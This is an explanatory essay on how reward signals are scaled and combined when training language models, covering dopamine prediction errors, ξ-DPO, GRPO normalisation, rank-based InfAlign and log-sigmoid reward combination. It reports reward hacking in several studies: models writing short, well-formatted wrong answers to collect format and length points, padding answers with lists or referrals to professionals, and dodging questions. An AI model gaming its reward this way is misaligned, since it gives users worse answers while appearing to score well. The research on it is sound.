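Takahashi and colleagues also hope that the rule describes how animals learn. Dopamine neurons fire faster than usual when a reward is better than expected and slower when it is worse, much like a TD error. The response is nonlinear. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* explains that firing rates cannot fall below zero, so they have less room to fall after a bad surprise than to rise after a good one.

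Takahashi and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2024 as evidence that the relationship is nonlinear. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the 2020 study found that dopamine neurons weigh good and bad surprises differently, and that the reward at which the response changes sign differs between neurons. This nonlinearity depends on the direction of the error, whereas a Weber-type rule requires the response to shrink as the expected value grows. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found such a rule in brain activity related to TD learning.

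*The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* (Karin and Alon, 2022) makes a stronger case for a logarithm. It fits a logarithmic curve to the responses of dopamine neurons in five mice to different amounts of water. The fit is almost perfect (r² = 0.999), but the curve has three adjustable parameters and there were only seven amounts, so other curves that flatten out might fit about as well.

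Karin and Alon's more interesting evidence comes from monkeys that saw pictures, each signalling a 50% chance of a drink of a particular size (0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml). The neurons responded equally to the drink itself at all three sizes. Karin and Alon explain this by noting that delivery doubles the expected reward whatever its size, so a logarithmic signal rises by ln 2. The Weber–Fechner update would also be the same for all three sizes.

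Other researchers think the brain divides prediction errors by the spread of the possible rewards. The monkey experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because a 50% chance of a drink has a mean and a standard deviation that are both half the drink's size. A brain-imaging study in people supports scaling by spread. In *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (Diederen, Spencer and colleagues, 2016), participants predicted rewards in a scanner, and their midbrain response rose more steeply with the error when rewards varied less.

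Another experiment on two monkeys, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, kept the spread of the gambles fixed and changed their average. In each of three gambles, the monkeys received 0.15 ml more juice than expected, for totals of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 ml. If dopamine responses scaled with spread, all three would be equal. Under Weber's law, they would fall in proportion to 0.47, 0.21 and 0.13, the logarithms of the ratios of received to expected juice. The measured responses were 0.7, 1.4 and 0.6. The largest was in the middle, where the monkeys' choices showed that they valued extra juice most. A learning rule modelled on these neurons would therefore make smaller updates at both low and high values.

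## Scoring an answer against its rivals

The Weber–Fechner update needs a reward with a true zero, which a reward model's scores lack. Language-model training usually compares several answers to the same prompt, which gives another way to make the signal relative. A developer can divide the gap between two answers' scores by the size of those scores, divide it by the spread of scores across a whole group of answers, or keep only each answer's rank.

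### Dividing a gap by the size of the scores

DPO, which trains a language model directly on chosen and rejected answers, needs a second model in memory as a reference. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) does without one. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

a(y) = log π(y|x) / number of tokens in y

An answer whose tokens each have a probability of 37% scores −1, and one whose tokens each have a probability of 5% scores −3. Averaging stops long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The loss is

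Loss = −log σ(β × [a(chosen) − a(rejected)] − γ)

where β is a multiplier and γ is the margin.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, argue that β and γ are hard to set because the best values depend on how far apart a dataset's answers already are. They trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with SimPO at several values of the margin γ. Cutting γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on pairs with small gaps but barely changed it on pairs with large gaps (31% to 30%).

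The multiplier β also determines how much each pair influences training. A pair pushes on the model with strength β × [1 − σ(β × gap − γ)]. With γ = 0 and a gap of 0.5, the push is 0.38 when β is 5 and 0.07 when β is 10, so the higher setting nearly removes a pair that the model already ranks correctly. For a pair in the wrong order, with a gap of −0.5, the same change raises the push from 4.6 to 9.9, so a developer cannot use β to adjust one effect without the other.

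Two earlier methods adapt these settings during training. β-DPO varies β with the size of the gaps, and AlphaDPO gives each pair its own γ. AlphaDPO computes that margin with a reference model, so it needs the extra memory that SimPO avoided, and it adds another setting.

ξ-DPO divides instead:

m = [a(chosen) − a(rejected)] / |a(chosen) + a(rejected)|

If the chosen answer scores −1 and the rejected one −3, m is 2/4 = 0.5. If they score −10 and −30, m is 20/40, which is also 0.5, although the difference between the scores is ten times as large. Multiplying both scores by β does not change m, because β cancels.

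Log-probabilities can be divided this way because they have a true zero, which means that the model is certain of the text. Their unit is arbitrary because it depends on the base of the logarithm, but changing the base multiplies every log-probability by the same factor, which also cancels. A reward model's scores can't be divided this way because their zero is arbitrary.

The division turns out to be a logarithm in disguise. Let ρ be the rejected answer's log-probability divided by the chosen answer's, which is 3 in both examples. Then

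m = (ρ − 1) / (ρ + 1) = tanh(½ ln ρ)

The function tanh hardly changes small numbers and keeps large ones between −1 and 1. At ρ = 1.2, m and ½ ln ρ are both about 0.09. At ρ = 19, ½ ln ρ is 1.47 but m is only 0.9. So for scores of this kind, relative scaling is close to log scaling when ρ is near 1, but it is bounded.

The identity gives the value of m but not the way training changes it. Fan and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant when they compute updates, so training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score equally hard. With scores of −1 and −3, training on the true logarithm of the ratio would raise the chosen answer's score three times as hard as it lowered the rejected answer's. The denominator still affects the size of the push. Scores of −10 and −30 give the same m as −1 and −3 but a tenth of the push, much as the Weber–Fechner update shrinks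 when values are large.

The same m can also correspond to different probability ratios between the chosen and rejected answers. Average log-probabilities per token of −1 and −3 give an m of 0.5, and so do −0.1 and −0.3. The chosen answer's tokens are on average 7.4 times as probable as the rejected answer's in the first case, and 1.2 times as probable in the second.

The complete loss is

Loss = [LeakyReLU(ξ − m)]²

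where ξ is the target for m. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction, so a pair that has already passed the target has almost no further effect.

Fan and colleagues choose ξ before training. They compute m for every pair with the starting model and set ξ to a high percentile of those values. They use the 95th percentile if a strong reward model built the dataset, because such a model can rank answers of similar quality, and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. The resulting targets ran from 0.28 to 0.90. By the tanh identity, these correspond to log-probability ratios of about 1.8 and 19. The margin thus comes from the language model's probabilities, not from human grades of how much better the chosen answer is.

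The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, data from a stronger reward model | 24.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
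| Mistral 7B | 19.0 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 2 to 3 points everywhere and lost to AlphaDPO once. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the differences from AlphaDPO are hard to tell from chance. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, ξ-DPO scored 8.2 on the first Llama model against SimPO's 8.0, and 7.7 on Mistral against 7.6. On the second Llama model both scored 8.0, slightly below the untrained model's 8.1. In a test of writing database queries, which a program can check by running them, ξ-DPO reached 69.0% and SimPO 68.7%, up from 51.0% before training.

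None of these results isolates the effect of the ratio. Fan and colleagues argue that removing the division would not give a meaningful variant, because the division defines the method. But they could have applied the same one-sided loss to SimPO's plain gap, with a target from the same percentile, to show what the division adds.

Removing LeakyReLU cut the second Llama model's score from 57.5 to 21.7, below its starting score. Without LeakyReLU, the squared loss pulls pairs that are already well separated back towards the target. The percentile matters nearly as much. Moving it from the 95th to the 90th lowered the same model's score by about a point, but raising it to the 99.9th cut the score to 19.2, and the model began to repeat itself. The gains over SimPO may therefore come more from the one-sided loss and the choice of target than from relative scaling.

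### Dividing by the spread of a group

In reinforcement learning, the model can write many answers to a prompt, so each one has more than one rival. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative ones less probable. Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, the advantage doesn't depend on the rewards' zero point or unit, so the formula is meaningful even for a reward model's scores.

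Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and a checker gives 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the spread is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.33 ≈ 2.65. If four are correct, the mean and the spread are both 0.5, and each correct answer has an advantage of 1.0. Without dividing by the spread, a correct answer's advantage would be 0.875 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

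Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected that dividing by the spread gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or almost never solves, which they called a "question-level difficulty bias". Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops this division. It also drops a division by the answer's length, which had penalised long wrong answers less than short ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with both changes at once. The clearest gain was shorter wrong answers, which the length change explains, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread.

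Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the division does to a whole group. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update is exactly

update = spread × (average direction of the correct answers − average direction of the wrong ones)

An answer's direction is the change to the model's parameters that would make that answer more probable. Without the division, the multiplier is the spread squared, so it falls from 0.33 to 0.11 for the group with one correct answer and from 0.5 to 0.25 for the evenly split group.

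*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the division as giving nearly decided prompts the most influence. That is true of a single correct answer's advantage, but an evenly split prompt still produces the larger update if correct and incorrect answers differ as much in direction on both prompts. Its update is 2.3 times as large without the division and 1.5 times as large with it.

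The divisor also determines the goal of training. In large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the success rate p averaged over prompts, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests a method called MaxRL, which divides by the group mean. The slope of ln p is the slope of p divided by p, so MaxRL puts success rates on a logarithmic scale.

| Divisor | Advantage of a correct answer, 1 of 8 correct | Advantage of a correct answer, 4 of 8 correct | Quantity that training raises | Gain from 5% to 10% success, relative to 50% to 55% |
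|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 0.875 | 0.5 | p | 1 |
| Spread (GRPO) | 2.65 | 1.0 | 2 arcsin √p | 1.9 |
| Mean (MaxRL) | 7.0 | 1.0 | ln p | 7.3 |

GRPO's scale therefore falls between the linear and logarithmic ones. Unlike on a logarithmic scale, though, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 5% to 10%. Statisticians have long used the arcsine because it evens out sampling noise, so equal steps on it are about equally easy to detect with a given number of trials. Fechner similarly built his scale of sensation from just-noticeable differences.

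Extra weight on hard prompts may be useful. Ge, Liang and colleagues (*Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, 2026) defend the division as an automatic step size. When a prompt's success rate is near 0 or 1, the slope of the objective changes slowly as the model learns, so training can safely take longer steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics three times with each method. It reached 87.1% on the harder problems with the division and 84.2% without it, and 97.2% and 95.1% on the easier ones. They used the learning rate that was best without the division, which makes the comparison more convincing.

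With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems, scores were almost the same with the division (85.9%) as without it (86.1%). Ge and colleagues also tried picking prompts in proportion to their spread and then dividing by that spread. The two steps cancel on average, so training follows the plain success rate but keeps the automatic step size. This version scored 87.1%.

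Ge and colleagues point out that with eight answers and right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the spread of the rewards can favour one mixed group over another by a factor of at most 1.5. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rates at which Llama 3.1 8B had solved them. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached a 99% success rate with the division and 88% without it. Part of that lead may reflect faster learning overall, because the spread of right-or-wrong rewards never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

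Small-scale tests also found modest effects. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same kind of grade-school mathematics. Dropping the two divisions that Liu and colleagues criticised gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. That difference is about as large as the gap between the two runs. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the factor 1/spread was about 17% larger on the hardest prompts than on easy ones, averaging 2.84 against 2.43.

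That last study points to a bigger problem for hard prompts. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, with or without the division. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets eight wrong answers 66% of the time. The hardest prompts contributed an update on only 2.14 steps per training run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal and draws replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation it learned fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. Discarding these groups also means that every correct answer is compared with at least one wrong answer, so it looks better relative to its group than it should, especially on easy prompts. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread rescales this bias without removing it.

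The division matters more when rewards have many possible values, because the spread can then be tiny. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines models that recommend items to people, with rewards estimated from a limited number of responses. Suppose seven answers have a reward of 0.50 and the eighth has 0.51. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it were the only correct answer among eight. (The figure is 2.47, not 2.65, because this version of the spread divides by seven instead of eight.) If the difference of 0.01 is noise, the model learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference between right and wrong answers. Dividing by the spread of rewards across the whole batch of prompts avoids this. With a batch spread of 0.3, the advantage would be about 0.03.

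The same thing can happen with a reward model's scores. Suppose two answers differ by 0.1 points, so that raters prefer the better one 52% of the time, and the group's spread is also 0.1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the best policy gives the better answer 2.7 times as often as the other. Dividing by the spread raises the gap to 1. If the spread stays fixed, the best policy then gives the better answer about 22,000 times as often. Group normalisation can therefore worsen preference collapse on prompts where people are nearly indifferent.

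Groups of two are the extreme case, because the division then gives one answer +1 and the other −1, however large or small the difference between them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points this out in a study of rewards that depend on the other answers, such as a bonus for variety. In larger groups, the division shifted the balance at which training settles by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no regular relationship between the size of the shift and the number of answers. All the methods in the study were trained without the division.

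Developers have not settled on one version. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* that the Indian company Gnani.AI still divided by the group's spread when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. It drew 16 answers per prompt and replaced groups in which every answer received the same reward. The evidence suggests that either choice is reasonable for right-or-wrong rewards, but the spread of the batch is the safer divisor for graded rewards.

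### Keeping only the rank

Some methods deliberately discard the size of the difference between scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer with 100 answers drawn from the reference model for the same prompt. It replaces the answer's score with u, the share of the 100 that the answer outscores, counting ties as half. An answer that beats 93 of the 100 has u = 0.93.

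One reason is that developers commonly judge a trained model by its win rate, meaning how often its answers beat the reference model's. The average of u is that win rate, as judged by the reward model. Another reason is that score gaps mean different things on different prompts. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 reference answers to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with the ranks. On most prompts the two diverged, in ways that varied by prompt. A one-point gain could therefore lift an answer past many rivals on one prompt and few on another.

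Rescaling the reward also doesn't change u, because u depends only on ranks. If answer A scores higher than answer B, it still does after the developer takes logarithms, square roots or any other increasing function of the scores. The choice of scale matters only in the next step, where InfAlign applies a function Φ to u and then trains on Φ(u) instead of the reward, with the usual KL penalty.

Training on u itself maximises the win rate for a given amount of movement away from the reference model. Training on the logarithm of u makes the best policy proportional to π₀(y) × u^(1/β). With β = 1/3 the factor is u³, which gives the same distribution as drawing four answers from the reference model and keeping the best. A model trained this way beats a single reference answer 80% of the time. The logarithm here reproduces a particular way of selecting answers and has nothing to do with perception.

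Balashankar and colleagues focused mainly on how people will use the trained model. If a developer plans to draw four answers from it and show the best one, the top ranks matter most. The logarithm suits this use poorly because it counts a rise in u from 0.9 to 1.0 about half as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.5. The function e^(10u), which worked nearly as well as the best possible one, counts the higher step about 150 times as much. Someone trying to break a model's safety training can also draw many answers and keep the most harmful one. For that case, Balashankar and colleagues used −e^(−10u), which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest ranks.

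They could work out these functions on simple simulated models because u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward model. They then trained Google's language model PaLM 2 on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger model acted as judge, and its verdicts matched human preferences about 77% of the time.

With best-of-four selection, InfAlign's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries. When the worst of four answers counted, its win rate for harmlessness was up to 5% higher. With plain u and one answer per prompt, InfAlign did better than its main competitors on the dialogues and matched them on the summaries. It performed about as well as GRPO, which also removes the zero and the unit of the scores for each prompt.

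Ranks protect against some errors in the reward model. If the reward model mistakenly gives a strange answer a score of 50 when good answers get 2, the strange answer's rank is still at most 1. Balashankar and colleagues report that ranking reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers.

This scoring discards the size of every difference, including differences that matter. Suppose one prompt requests a haiku, and the reference model's 100 poems are all about equally good. Another asks for a drug dose, and ten of the 100 answers are dangerous. Moving from u = 0.05 to u = 0.15 on the second prompt replaces a dangerous answer with a safe one, but it raises the reward by the same 0.1 as swapping one passable haiku for another. Because rewards have the same range on both prompts, training also allows the model to move equally far from the reference model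 on each. A function such as −e^(−10u) puts more weight on the bottom of the ranking, but it does this for the haikus as well as the drug doses.

Estimating u from samples loses further detail. Balashankar and colleagues guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every estimate from 100 samples lies within about 0.14 of the true rank. The scale is least informative at the top, because an answer that beats all 100 samples gets u = 1 however good it is. Once the trained model regularly beats the reference model, the reward no longer separates its good answers from its best ones.

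## Combining several rewards

A score or a rank rates an answer on one scale, but developers usually want answers to be good in several ways. They typically combine the separate scores in a weighted sum, where a very high score for one quality can hide a failure on another.

### Sums and products

Suppose two answers score (9, 1) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and harmlessness, on scales with a true zero. Adding the scores gives 10 and 8, so training favours the first answer, although it is nearly as harmful as the scale allows. Adding their natural logarithms gives 2.20 and 2.77, so training favours the second. Adding logarithms ranks answers in the same order as multiplying their scores, which here gives 9 and 16.

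Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that the sum of several rewards can rise during training while accuracy falls. They trained models on mathematics with GRPO and three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earn 2 points out of 3, although none of the three rewards was faulty in itself.

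A product would give those answers 0. It would also give 0 to a correct answer in the wrong format, so the model would earn nothing until it got everything right. Yuan and colleagues kept the sum but adjusted its weights during training, raising the weight of any reward that lagged, fluctuated or stopped improving. A 4-billion-parameter model then averaged 60.7% accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 37.5% with fixed weights and 55.9% before training. Its format score was 70, compared with 94 with fixed weights, and the plain average of all three scores was also lower. The adaptive method is therefore better only if correctness matters more than format, which a developer has to decide. The accuracy gap was smaller with PPO in place of GRPO, at 54.3% for fixed weights and 57.8% for adaptive weights.

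A product has a clear advantage over a sum because the scores need no common unit. If a developer multiplies every harmlessness score in the opening example by 10, the sums become 19 and 44 and their order reverses. The products become 90 and 160, in the same order as before. However, the ranking by product depends on where each scale puts its zero. Adding 4 to every score turns the answers into (13, 5) and (8, 8), with products of 65 and 64, so the lopsided answer ranks first again. Reward-model scores have an arbitrary zero, so the product of two raw scores means little. Two bad scores of −3 even multiply to a positive 9.

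### The logarithm of the chance of being good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, avoided the arbitrary zero by taking the logarithm of a probability instead of a score. For each quality, the developer picks a reference answer and counts any other answer as good if raters would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model the chance of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The transformed reward, known as the log-sigmoid, is

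u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

An added constant cancels out here, as it does in any score gap.

The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues want the trained model to write what the reference model would write if it wrote only good answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each answer should be proportional to π₀(y) × P(good). Maximizing u with a KL penalty of weight β gives a policy proportional to π₀(y) × e^(u/β). With β = 1, the two match if u is the logarithm of P(good). The logarithm cancels the exponential and is unrelated to perception.

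With two qualities, the goal is an answer that is good on both. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, the chance of passing both is the product of the separate chances, and its logarithm is a sum:

u = ln σ(r₁ − r_ref₁) + ln σ(r₂ − r_ref₂)

Adding transformed scores therefore acts like a logical AND. For example, one answer might beat the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Measured from the references, the first answer's raw scores are 2.20 and 2.20, and the second's are −0.20 and 4.60. Both pairs add up to about 4.4, so a raw sum treats the answers as equal. However, the first answer has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both qualities, and the second has a 45% chance. With β = 1, the transform makes the first answer 1.8 times as likely as the second if the reference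 model gives both equally often.

The log-sigmoid is close to a straight line that levels off at a maximum, so it hardly resembles a logarithmic curve in the score itself. Raising a score from 5 points below the reference to 4 below adds 0.99 to the reward, while raising it from 4 above to 5 above adds 0.01. If both qualities are well below their references, the transformed scores still add up much like raw ones. For example, answers at (−9, −1) and (−5, −5) both have a raw sum of −10, and their transformed sums are −10.3 and −10.0. The AND behavior matters most once one of the qualities has reached its reference.

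Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's public dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weightings, and trained with KL penalties of different strengths. An answer won if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better at every distance from the starting model.

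When the KL penalty was weak, the models trained on raw scores got worse as they moved further from the starting model, which is a sign of reward hacking. In separate runs on a single quality, raw scores led models to format answers as lists or to tell users to see a professional, and the transform made both less common. A strong penalty leaves little room for reward hacking, and so does drawing up to 191 answers from the starting model and keeping the best, which involves no training. The transformed sum still did better than the raw sum in both cases, so Wang and colleagues credit the AND for most of the gain there.

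That is the best evidence that the combination rule itself matters, but the test favored this result. It counted a win only when every condition was met, which a weighted sum does not aim for. The judge had also learned from the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

The results depend heavily on the reference. For helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues set it at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's answers to each prompt, and for harmlessness they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". When they fixed the reference at a score of 0 for every prompt, the helpfulness results were worse than with raw scores. For the combined training, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. With a lower reference, a quality reaches its ceiling sooner, and training then turns to the other quality. The developer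 therefore still has to choose the trade-off, but does so by setting the references instead of the weights in a sum.

### A transform from economics

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe sensible utility functions. The paper illustrates them with bread. More bread always adds utility, but each extra loaf adds less than the one before. The value of another loaf approaches zero as the amount of bread becomes unlimited, and grows without limit as bread runs out. Bernoulli's logarithm meets all of these conditions.

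Since preference scores can be negative, Maura-Rivero and colleagues adapted the function:

new score = ln(r − t + 1) if r is above t
new score = b × (r − t) if r is at or below t

The threshold t marks a satisfactory score, and b sets how heavily the function penalises anything below it. A third setting, the curvature, controls the shape above the threshold, which is a straight line when the curvature is 0 and a logarithm when it is 1. With t = 0, b = 2 and a curvature of 1, a score of 3 becomes 1.39 and a score of −3 becomes −6. Below the threshold the slope stays at b, so the condition about running out of bread no longer holds.

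They used Google's Gemma 2B both as the model to train and as the basis for two reward models, again with Anthropic's dialogues. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score to it. A search over settings selected t = 0, b = 2 and the logarithm. According to the 2026 workshop version of the paper, the judge was Gemma 2 27B, which compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. It rated 55% of the harmlessness comparisons as ties. The new model won 75% of the remaining harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the untied helpfulness comparisons.

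The table shows the effect of switching off one part of the function at a time. A tie counts as half a win, so a score of 50% means no difference from the plain sum.

| Version of the transform | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above the threshold, double penalty below | 61% | 52% |
| Double penalty only | 57% | 59% |
| Logarithm only | 57% | 27% |

The double penalty on its own did about as well as the full function, so the logarithm contributed little. Using the logarithm alone made the model dodge questions, which is odd because shrinking the reward for extra harmlessness should have given it less reason to dodge.

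Random variation may explain some of this. The 2025 version of the paper also reports runs that transformed only the helpfulness score. With a curvature of 0 and b = 1, the formula subtracts t, so a threshold of −3 adds 3 points to every helpfulness score, which does not change the best policy. Yet the model trained this way won 75% of its untied comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, the same as the headline result. Adding 5 points instead gave 47% on harmlessness and 57% on helpfulness. Either training runs vary a great deal by chance, or a constant shift disturbs training in practice. Either way, a 75% win rate is weak evidence that the function's shape helps.

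### Penalising losses more than gains

Researchers had proposed similar functions for agents before anyone applied them to language models. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, wanted an agent to do its task without causing harm on the side. Their most successful function treats gains and losses differently:

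f(x) = ln(x + 1) for gains, and 1 − e^(−x) for losses

This function turns a gain of 3 into 1.39 and a loss of 3 into −19.1. Unlike the signed logarithm, it magnifies large losses. Smith and colleagues assigned zero to the result of doing nothing and required the function to keep the sign of every outcome, so that an agent can tell whether acting is better than not acting.

They tested the new function in four small grid worlds, with one reward for the task and another for avoiding side effects, such as dropping a bottle. They mainly compared it with a method that first brings the side-effect reward up to a threshold and then pursues the task. After training, the two methods scored about the same. During training, the new function scored 6.5 in a world with breakable bottles, compared with 1.8 for the threshold method and 1.5 for a plain sum of the rewards. In a world where the agent must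 avoid pushing a box into a corner, the new function scored −10.3 and the threshold method 10.8.

That failure was partly due to the units. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect rewards by 10, the new function scored 10.9 in the box world, slightly above its rival. Unlike a pure product, ln(x + 1) depends on the unit because of the 1 inside the logarithm. The function also beat the threshold method on breakable bottles when applied to the agent's learned values, but not when applied to the rewards.

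### The same rule across people

The scores to combine can also come from different people. Suppose one answer brings two people benefits of 9 and 1, and another brings them 4 and 4. The first answer has the higher utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of the benefits (10 against 8), but the second has the higher Nash welfare, which is their product (16 against 9). The product comes from Nash bargaining, which *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes as a way to divide joint gains that is both fair and Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Each person's gain is measured from what they would get without an agreement, which serves as the zero of the scale, much as the reference answer does for the log-sigmoid.

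*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) cites Arrow's theorem that no rule for merging people's rankings can meet a certain set of fairness and rationality criteria all at once. To get around this, theorists turned to rules that combine numerical benefits instead.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses Nash welfare as its main rule for training on several parties' preferences because it balances increasing total welfare with avoiding severe inequality. It also analyzes the utilitarian rule and the egalitarian rule, which depends only on the worst-off party's welfare. The upper bound on the error shrinks with more data at the same rate under all three rules, so the choice between them is mainly ethical.

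The three rules correspond to different amounts of curvature in the economists' function. A curvature of 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the product, and as the curvature grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. The drawback of this last, egalitarian rule is that it can reject an answer that is far better on one score and only slightly worse on the other. Given answers scoring (9, 1) and (1.1, 1.1), it picks the second because 1.1 is more than 1. The product rule picks the first because 9 is more than 1.21.

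A product of rewards still magnifies noise near zero, as the Weber–Fechner update does. The log-sigmoid limits this problem because it is almost linear below the reference, so a one-point gain counts about the same from a very low score as from a fairly low one.

Developers sometimes want the worst score to weigh heavily in the combined reward. A molecule that binds strongly, for example, can still be useless as a drug if it fails another requirement. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains language models to design molecules that must meet several pharmacological requirements, and rejects the plain average because of "implicit sacrifice", in which the model maximises an easy property by completely violating another. It instead uses either a geometric mean, which ranks molecules in the same order as a product, or a smooth version of the minimum.

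### Capping and relative scaling

Both the log-sigmoid and the economic transform flatten high scores, where a reward model is least reliable. Their gains could therefore come entirely from limiting over-optimised scores rather than from relative scaling. Experiments with a single reward model can test this, because they don't combine rewards.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of reshaping the same scores when training Gemma 2 2B with PPO and a weak KL penalty. The paper's own method, Preference as Reward, uses the probability σ(r − r_ref) rather than its logarithm, so the reward has a floor as well as a ceiling. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

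| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus the running mean, divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid (Preference as Reward) | 70.8% |

For a single reward, keeping it between fixed limits seems to matter more than the shape of the curve. The two best methods both do this, and one of them is linear. Clipping around the running mean probably failed because the mean rises with the scores, which raises the upper limit. The log-sigmoid did far better than raw scores, but it has no lower limit and ended slightly below the starting model. In a separate test, capping scores at a fixed level also reduced reward hacking, as did a stronger KL penalty.

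The sigmoid's advantage was also narrower than the table suggests. Fu and colleagues report that it did little to improve the best model reached during training and mainly kept the model from collapsing afterwards, which gives developers more time to stop training. It helped less with GRPO than with PPO. They suspect this is because very large rewards mostly harm the separate network that PPO uses to estimate values, which GRPO lacks. On Anthropic's dialogues, *GEOALIGN* (2026) found that the sigmoid was the strongest existing safeguard for GRPO, though the paper's own method of curating the sampled answers scored higher.

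With several rewards, a ceiling does not solve every problem, because the qualities may conflict. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove that a small training step improves a quality if the model's current answers with higher combined reward also tend to score higher on that quality. Taking logarithms can change which quality gets worse without removing the conflict. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (9, 1) and (4, 4). The plain sum is higher for the first answer, so training on it raises helpfulness and lowers harmlessness. The sum of logarithms is higher for the second, so training on it raises harmlessness and lowers helpfulness.

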